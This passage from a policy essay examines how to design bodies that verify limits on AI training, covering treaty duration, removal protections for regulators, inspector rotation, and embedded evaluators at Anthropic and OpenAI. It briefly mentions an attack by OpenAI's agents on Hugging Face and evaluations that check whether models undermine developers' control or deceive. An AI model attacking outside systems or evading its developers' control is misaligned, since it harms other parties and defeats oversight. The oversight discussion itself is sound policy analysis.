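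The snapback also did little for monitoring. Iran responded by moving to suspend an inspection agreement it had reached with the IAEA only weeks earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A year later, in a statement listed by Newsroom America, Britain's ambassador told the UN General Assembly that vetoes had ended the panel of experts on Iran, although the sanctions remained binding. The snapback mechanism protected the sanctions from a veto but did not protect the panel that would report on compliance with them.

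### Duration rules in proposed AI agreements

Two recent proposals for limiting AI training by treaty make opposite choices about duration.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The institute considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters in that time.

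Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an agreement that would end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on training. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

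Finke chose a short term partly because governments are likely to change their minds about AI quickly and may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot easily leave. This is an advantage, but Finke also considers a fixed time limit a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, and warns that developers who expect an agreement to end could spend its last months preparing to expand. The UN cases raise another problem, that a government could let the five years run out once inspectors had begun to suspect it. Finke suggests that the approval of only some members might be enough to move to the next phase, which would help if the suspected state's approval was not required.

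In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock leaves the limits and inspections in force. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require that consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The veto would no longer put the whole body at risk every year, but it could still keep inspectors out of the sites that matter most. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the data the inspectors collect, for use in their own intelligence work.

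The draft also has something close to a snapback. If inspectors cannot be confident that a declared cluster is doing only permitted work, its owner must switch it off. A country that obstructs inspectors would lose the use of its chips, a much quicker penalty than sanctions. The penalty would work only for clusters that inspectors know about.

| Duration rule | Result of a deadlock | Examples | Main danger for chip verification |
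|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Monitoring ends | North Korea panel, Syria mechanism, Finke's proposal | A suspected state waits for the end date |
| Indefinite, with reviews | Monitoring continues under the old rules | NPT, draft by Scher and colleagues | Limits go out of date, and states block individual inspections |
| Snapback | Penalties return | Iran deal | Rivals reject the result, and inspectors may lose access |

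### A dispute over missing chips

Suppose the United States and China agree to let a joint body count the chips in their largest data centres. In return, the United States and its allies relax some of their chip export controls, and China relaxes its controls on rare earths, which many high-tech products need. In the fourth year, inspectors find 20,000 fewer chips at one site than its owner declared.

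If the monitoring body has a five-year mandate, the country with missing chips can spend a year promising an explanation and then decline to renew, so the body closes before anyone finds out where the chips went. With an indefinite mandate, that country has to keep admitting inspectors, openly refuse them or give notice that it is leaving. The other country learns something from each choice. Under a snapback, refusing to explain the missing chips would bring back the trade restrictions within weeks unless both countries agreed to wait.

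Governments could not rely on satellites to monitor limits on compute as they did to monitor New START. Satellites can find a large data centre and help estimate how much power it uses, but they cannot show what the chips are computing or whether someone has secretly moved 20,000 of them. A country could also use hidden chips faster than it could change most of its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding warheads across the American submarine fleet would take many months. A country with enough hidden chips could finish a dangerous training run in that time. Limits on compute would therefore be unlikely to survive three years without inspections.

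An indefinite mandate with frequent reviews is the best basis for such a body, and a snapback could give it some force. The trigger should be a fact that inspectors can record, such as 30 days without access to a declared site. The trigger in the Iran deal was one side's belief that a serious breach had occurred, which invited a dispute about motives. A narrow trigger would miss subtler cheating but would be harder for rivals to deny. The snapback should last as long as the limits it protects, and the inspectors' budget and appointments should continue automatically during a dispute.

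Governments may refuse an indefinite commitment at first. They could instead agree to a five-year term that renews automatically unless a member gives public notice a year in advance. A country under suspicion could end the inspections this way, but it would have to announce its decision while the inspectors were still at work.

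## Fixed and staggered terms for the people in charge

Anyone who can appoint and dismiss the people running a monitoring body can control it without changing its mandate, even if that mandate is permanent. Legislatures have therefore long set rules on how long board members serve and who may remove them. American law changed sharply on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will.

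### How the rules are meant to work

The president appoints the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and protects consumers, with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has seven governors who serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president needs a "cause" to dismiss one. Unlike FTC commissioners, governors who have served a full term may not serve another.

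A fixed term stops a leader from staying indefinitely, and protection from dismissal lets that leader refuse a president's request for a favour. Staggered terms prevent one government from replacing the whole board at once and keep some experienced members in place. The limit on members from any one party ensures that someone on the board has a motive to object. A ban on reappointment removes one reason to please whoever makes the appointments, though it may lead members to think about their next job, which is often in the regulated industry.

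Simple arithmetic shows how much staggering slows a takeover. If a board has *n* members with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, one term ends every *T*/*n* years. A president who starts with no allies on the board needs (*n* + 1)/2 vacancies for a majority. Waiting for them takes at most

*T*(*n* + 1)/(2*n*) years

For the FTC that is 7 × 6/10 = 4.2 years, slightly more than one presidential term. For the Federal Reserve it is 14 × 8/14 = 8 years, or two full terms.

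Control usually shifts sooner, because members resign early and the president's party already holds some seats. In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, and President Trump's nominee for the empty seat would have given Republicans a majority. The rules protected a minority of two who could vote against the majority and explain why in public, but they would not have kept him from controlling the agency for long.

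These rules do much less against capture by industry, because they protect a captured official as well as an honest one. William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal in 1933 resulted in the leading case on the subject, had close ties to lumber companies that the agency had investigated.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld this protection for the same agency. The Court overturned that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

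Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's first words on the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. Because no president can carry out the laws alone, Roberts reasoned, other officials must use the president's power, and voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can fire them. He found the same view in the First Congress, which debated the removal of department heads in 1789, and in a 1926 ruling on the dismissal of a postmaster.

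The 1935 Court had avoided that conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, all of which is executive power. He also doubted that protection from dismissal keeps an agency out of politics. He argued that an agency shielded from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress, and quoted in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices.

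Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on dismissing officials, and that Congress had been creating such agencies since 1887 with the agreement of more than a dozen presidents. Those presidents still had influence, because they usually chose the chair and could use the budget process. For anyone designing a regulator, her more important argument is the practical one that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat a party limit by firing the other party's members, can cut any term short, and could reduce a board to its chair. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left.

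Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the ruling also gives the president control of these agencies' wide powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress granted those powers when it believed the agencies would be independent. It could take them back only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

The majority had no real answer to Sotomayor's practical argument, and one of its own historical examples supports her. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Fixed terms now carry the same condition in any American agency whose members exercise executive power.

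### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Bill Pulte, who then ran the federal housing finance regulator, accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Within days Trump declared her dismissed. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history, and Cook's term was due to run until 2038. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continues.

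The Court decided the case on a narrow point of procedure. Trump should have told Cook what the evidence was, given her a way to respond and set a deadline. Roberts, again writing for the majority, said that courts can review a president's reasons and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. Whether alleged misconduct meets it depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement would not be enough. The majority declined to define "cause" any further, so Trump could try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out.

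Roberts justified the exception with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and both influenced the money supply without answering to the president. Private shareholders chose most of the directors. At the Second Bank, the president appointed only five of 25. According to the majority, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition because the founders thought politicians should not control monetary policy.

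The two rulings are hard to reconcile. The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the governors' protection, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with Slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck the protection down if he had reached the question. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, which looks much like the work that made the FTC an executive agency. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists how much executive power protected governors may exercise as an open question.

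The directors of the early banks were also protected from dismissal, but the banks' charters still expired. Congress let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832.

A chip regulator would have great difficulty claiming a similar exception. The early history of export control is evidence against one, since Thomas Jefferson's government enforced the trade embargo of 1807 through customs collectors whom the president could dismiss.

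### What a term is still worth in Washington

For a board with executive power, a term now sets the latest date by which a member must leave, and the president can remove the member sooner. A president willing to fire commissioners therefore doesn't have to wait 4.2 years for expiring terms to open a majority of seats on the FTC, but the equivalent wait of 8 years at the Federal Reserve still applies.

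| Rule | What remains of it in a US agency with executive power |
|---|---|
| Fixed term | The appointment still ends on time, but the president can end it sooner |
| Protection from dismissal | Probably void everywhere except the Federal Reserve |
| Staggered terms | They slow a takeover only if the president chooses to wait |
| Party limit | The president can fire the minority and leave its seats empty |
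| Ban on reappointment | Members no longer hope for another term, but can still fear dismissal |

None of this changes chip licensing, because an under secretary of commerce runs American export controls, and that post has never had a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

A president can also take control of a small office without firing anyone. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A fixed term for the center's leader offers no protection while nobody holds the post permanently.

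The ruling matters more for new AI regulators. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, published by Aipolis, proposes a seven-member safety commission with its own funding and 14-year terms. The Federal Reserve's board has the same size and term length, but the commission would lack the history that led five justices to protect the Federal Reserve. If the commission could make rules or impose penalties, a president could probably remove all seven members in a day, though the Senate would have to confirm their successors.

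Several other proposals in Congress would rely on existing departments and agencies instead of creating a commission. The FRONTIER Act relies on the commerce secretary. The bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The FTC would enforce the measure described in Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). A few years ago, giving enforcement to the FTC would have put some distance between the White House and the AI companies, but it no longer does.

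### What happens when leaders leave early

Twenty-one American states adopted term limits for legislators between 1990 and 2000, and sixteen have them now. Supporters hoped to break up cosy relations between politicians and lobbyists, while critics predicted that power would move to people the limits did not cover.

Term limits for state legislators strengthened governors, as critics had predicted. John Carey and three other political scientists surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002. Those in states with limits reported more influence for governors and agency officials, and less for party leaders and committee chairs. The survey recorded only impressions, but Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser found supporting evidence in California's records. After limits took effect there, the legislature changed the governor's budget less often and its oversight of the executive declined.

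The evidence on whether term limits strengthen lobbyists and staff is more mixed. Long interviews in Michigan, where members of the lower house could serve only six years, suggested that inexperienced legislators relied more on lobbyists for information. A comparison of nine states found that lobbyists did not consistently gain influence, and that they lost contacts they had spent years building. Staff gained influence in some places, but in others experienced staff left along with the legislators.

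Term limits also affect how officials behave in their last term. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall found that state legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Regulators do not face voters, so a ban on reappointment may reduce their effort less. Still, an official with two years left and no prospect of another term has a reason to think about future employers.

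Unlike legislators, members of a regulatory board are full-time specialists with a permanent staff. But new members of a chip regulator would still know far less about the technology than the companies they oversee, and they would face a White House with its own plans. The evidence from the states is therefore an argument against terms of only two or three years.

Research on central banks shows that officials can leave long before their legal terms end. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the central bank laws of 72 countries with how often the head of the bank changed. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but between 1950 and 1989 heads served about 13 months on average. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing countries, where frequent turnover went with higher inflation.

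Some of that link runs in the opposite direction. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation and political instability made central bankers more likely to lose their jobs. Low turnover doesn't prove independence either, because a government has no reason to replace someone who always obeys. Even so, actual turnover is a better warning sign than the statute, and turnover at an AI regulator would be easy to publish.

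### Options for an American body

Congress can still discourage dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum rules, which stop a board from acting when too few members are present, and supermajority voting rules, which can require support from a member of the minority party.

Suppose a five-member board, with at most three members from one party, needs four votes to license the strongest chips for sale to China. A president who fired the two minority members would leave three, too few to approve a license. To resume sales, the president would have to nominate at least one replacement the Senate would confirm. The president could still pick a compliant member of the other party, so the Senate would have to examine nominees seriously.

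The same supermajority rule would backfire in an agency that imposes duties. If a data-centre regulator needed four votes to order an inspection, a president who disliked inspections could end them by firing two members. The National Labor Relations Board had no quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members, so it could not decide cases. The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. Supermajorities therefore suit permissions that should be hard to grant, while inspections and reporting should continue without a vote.

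Another option is to put the watchdog in Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier ruling that separated the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". For example, the president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office for a single 15-year term.

An auditor of this kind could examine chip licences, compare them with the stated rules and publish the results, but could not refuse a licence. The role would be useful only if the law guaranteed access to secret files. Such an auditor would have been well placed to look into the reported contact between Nvidia's lawyer and the Megaspeed investigators.

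Other proposals would set up temporary commissions. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission to work out what government should do about AI risk. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act* would have congressional leaders appoint the members within 45 days, with one co-chair from each party, and would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the commission's work. Such commissions can settle a policy, but they would probably have closed by the time someone needed to check whether officials were following it. For chip licensing, a permanent auditor's post with a single long term is a better use of the authority the Court left to Congress.

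### Terms in international bodies

The American ruling doesn't bind international bodies, so their founders can give members as much protection as governments will accept. The two best-known scientific panels on AI have fairly weak terms. The United Nations General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed all 40 together in February 2026, so their terms will also end together. This would be a serious flaw in a body that had to finish an investigation, but it matters little for a panel that only assesses research.

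The EU AI Act's scientific panel has more influence, since it can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model. The Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, for renewable two-year terms. An expert who wants another term depends on the Commission, which the alerts might embarrass. A single four-year term would remove that dependence.

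Renewal has already caused trouble in a body with real power, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. It later blocked all new appointments. Because one government could block replacements, the members' terms in effect set an expiry date for the whole body, and in December 2019 it fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

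A fixed term may not protect the head of an international body either. In 2002 the United States pressed for the removal of José Bustani, who was about a year into his second term as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the job.

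A body that counts chips in rival countries could avoid most of these problems with seven board members who each serve a single seven-year term. One seat would fall vacant each year, so a group of governments that won every appointment would need up to four years to gain a majority. Governments should choose a substitute along with each member, and the substitute should take over automatically if the governments cannot agree on a successor. An outside tribunal should have to confirm any alleged misconduct before a dismissal takes effect, because compensating Bustani after his dismissal did not help his organisation.

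The United States and China might insist on being able to recall their own nationals from the board. If they do, the chief inspector should be protected from removal instead. The inspector should come from neither country and be able to report missing chips without the board's permission.

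## Rotating inspectors, examiners and staff

A chief inspector can report missing chips only if the inspectors on site notice they are gone. Fixed terms for agency heads usually leave those same inspectors in place. Rotation moves them to other sites, or out of the agency altogether, after a set time.

Someone who has inspected one plant for years knows what normal operation looks like, which records tend to arrive late and which engineer will answer questions frankly. A newcomer has to learn all this, often from the people under inspection. But a long-serving inspector may have made friends at the plant and stopped checking things that have always been in order. They have also signed earlier reports, so reporting an old fault means admitting they missed it.

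### What happens when the same inspector comes back

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched seven years of government inspections at American medical-device plants with later product recalls. The risk of a later recall was about 20% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and more than 50% higher after the third. They attribute the increase to investigators growing complacent. However, investigators were not assigned at random, so plants that kept seeing the same person may have differed in other ways.

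Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) reached a similar result in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of almost 17,000 audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit. Teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations too. Experienced auditors therefore seem to report more violations, but fewer at sites they have already audited, which is an argument for moving inspectors between sites rather than making them leave the profession.

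Banking offers cleaner evidence, though it concerns rotation between agencies more than between individuals. State and federal regulators take turns examining American banks that have state charters, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that each gave the same banks between 1996 and 2011. Both use the same rating scale, so a bank's rating should not depend on whose turn it is. But federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by upgrading more often.

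Bank failures were more common where state regulators were more lenient than their federal counterparts. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were trying to win jobs in the industry. They linked the leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to more limited resources. Replacing one state examiner with another would probably have changed little, since the new one would have had the same concerns and budget.

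The strongest experiment changed who chose and paid the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

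Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that limiting how long an auditor may stay will achieve little if the client picks and pays the next one.

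### Compulsory rotation of company auditors

Governments have tested rotation most widely on company auditors. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but lets the company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

Studies of mandatory auditor rotation have had mixed results. Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms, normally after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than later on. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) studied a similar rule in South Korea and found that auditors charged higher fees and worked longer hours,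 but audit quality did not change significantly.

Changing the audit partner looks more promising than changing the whole firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used unusual data from China on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the last year suggests that people check more carefully when they know a successor will soon go through their files. The increase in the first year may be because the new partner sees the accounts afresh. Changing partners also loses less knowledge than changing firms, because the firm's records and junior staff stay in place.

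### How inspectorates limit postings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work full time and can walk into most areas without warning. Its long-standing policy limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. The inspector can then move to another plant and use the same training there.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. That may still be too long to keep examiners from becoming too familiar with the bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

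Turnover can also weaken oversight. In 2012 a trading office at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later reported that examiners in New York had planned to examine that office years earlier but never did. The team then lost much of what it knew about the bank when its staff changed in 2011. Those changes came from a reorganisation, but a badly planned rotation would cause the same loss of knowledge.

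The OPCW goes further and makes its professional staff leave altogether, normally after seven years. Its member states did not want a permanent bureaucracy, and turnover lets more countries place their nationals in the organisation. But few people know how to inspect a chemical weapons site safely, so member states have let the director-general extend some contracts beyond the limit and rehire former inspectors. An inspectorate for AI chips would draw on an even smaller group of experts and would probably need similar exceptions from the start.

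### How long a posting should be

If inspectors need two years to learn the job and the body replaces them at an even rate, the share still learning at any time is 2/*T*, where *T* is the length of a posting in years. That share is two-thirds with three-year postings, two-fifths with five-year postings and two-sevenths with seven-year postings.

If familiarity also starts to make inspectors more lenient after five years, the useful inspectors are those who have finished learning the job but have not yet served that long.

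| Length of posting | Still learning | Trained and alert | Too familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2/3 | 1/3 | None |
| 5 years | 2/5 | 3/5 | None |
| 7 years | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |

On these assumptions, the best posting ends when familiarity sets in. If inspectors began to soften after three years, three-year postings would be best, and only a third of inspectors would be both trained and alert. The medical-device results suggest that familiarity can set in early, though they are based on visits rather than years, and a resident inspector sees the plant every day.

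An oversight body can keep at least one trained inspector at a site by posting inspectors in pairs and replacing one at a time, provided each posting lasts at least twice as long as the training. If training takes two years and postings last four, a newcomer arrives every two years and joins a colleague who has just finished training. With three-year postings, the colleague has only 18 months of experience when the newcomer arrives, so neither is fully trained for the next six months.

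Inspectors who move between similar sites also have less to learn each time. Large AI data centres use many of the same chips and much of the same networking equipment, so someone who has inspected one could probably learn the next one within months.

### The revolving door

Rotating inspectors out of an agency, unlike rotating them between sites, risks sending them to work for the companies they inspected. An inspector who has to leave after seven years needs another job, and those companies often value the inspector's skills most. This movement between regulators and industry is known as the revolving door.

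The revolving door's effect on officials' judgement depends on what future employers reward. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill. A law firm that defends companies may want a former prosecutor with a tough record, whereas a patent applicant mostly wants its patents granted.

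A data-centre inspector who hopes for a job at a particular AI company has a reason not to embarrass it. The company might prefer to hire a strict inspector, who could find its weaknesses before the government does, but the inspector cannot be sure of this in advance.

American banking law generally bars a senior bank examiner from taking paid work from that bank for a year after leaving the government. A similar rule for AI would work well enough for an inspector of a single company, but less well for a licensing official who had dealt with every major chipmaker, since a ban on joining any of them could shut that person out of most of the industry. Long bans also discourage good candidates from taking oversight jobs, unless the government pays them during the ban.

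### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to host something like resident inspectors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access on the grounds that outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as those behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

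METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, a workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team has. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results, and evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

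Anthropic used that power heavily in the first weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

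Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though older terms let it veto the whole publication. But the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions, but readers may have to take more of those conclusions on trust.

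That trust is hard to give if the evaluators are too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and that AI companies have given it access and tokens for free use of their models.

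The objection about authority is correct, and the comparison with banking fails here because a bank cannot make its examiners leave. The objection about familiarity is partly right, but METR's report on Anthropic's research was hardly a favour to the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised fears about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds still more powerful AI, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Rotation would do little about the social ties, because a replacement from the same small community would probably have them too.

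### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms are narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

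The non-profit laboratory Transluce has a shorter pilot, which was due to start in early December. Its staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

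METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A waiting period for individual evaluators would not cover an AI company's purchase of the whole organisation that evaluates it.

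Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The terms improve on its earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company used to review and approve outside testers' publications, so it could block them.

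Neither company appears to have a rotation rule, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For now, the visits to OpenAI are so short that inexperience is a bigger risk than familiarity. If the job took two years to learn, a team that stayed for four months would be learning the whole time. Apollo and METR have worked with OpenAI before, which reduces this problem but also brings some of the familiarity that a short visit ought to prevent.

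The greater danger is that the company decides which evaluators return. Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but OpenAI has not yet settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. When a company has this control, a rotation rule could do harm, because the company could use it as an excuse to replace a troublesome evaluator. Rotation should follow a fixed calendar, and someone other than the company should choose the successor.

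### Verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would turn voluntary visits into a legal duty for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post, would issue the licences. The auditor would judge whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risks, including those from models the developer uses only internally, and would have a legal right to see unredacted records and question staff.

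Several rules in the bill protect the organisation's independence. The organisation must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot soften the report first. The developer may redact the public version, but officials can have overly broad redactions reviewed. The organisation must disclose its funding, and it loses its licence if it stops being independent of the AI industry.

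The bill also gives the organisation a reason to report faults. The organisation loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Auditors in Gujarat's old system had the opposite incentive, because a factory could drop an auditor who reported too much pollution.

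But the developer still chooses and hires the organisation, as Gujarat's factories did. The bill's verification rules don't limit how long the two can work together, require the lead assessor to change, or stop a developer from replacing a strict organisation with a more lenient one. The under secretary could write regulations on all of this, but one who wanted to please the industry could choose not to.

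The bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, a useful counterpart to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. To copy the rest of the experiment, Congress would need to require the government to assign organisations at random and pay them from a fund that all the large developers pay into. Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified organisations. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the supply is small. Until it grows, changing the lead assessor every five years would be more practical than changing the organisation.

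Each year Congress's auditor, the comptroller general, would report on how many verification organisations exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Congress should also ask for figures on how long each lead assessor has worked with the same developer, whether the number of faults found falls over time, and how many staff have left for AI companies. These figures could help reveal when assessors have become too familiar with a developer. A falling number of faults would show where to order a second assessment, though it would not prove that an assessor had become lenient, because the developer might have improved.

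### Inspectors for data centres and chip licences

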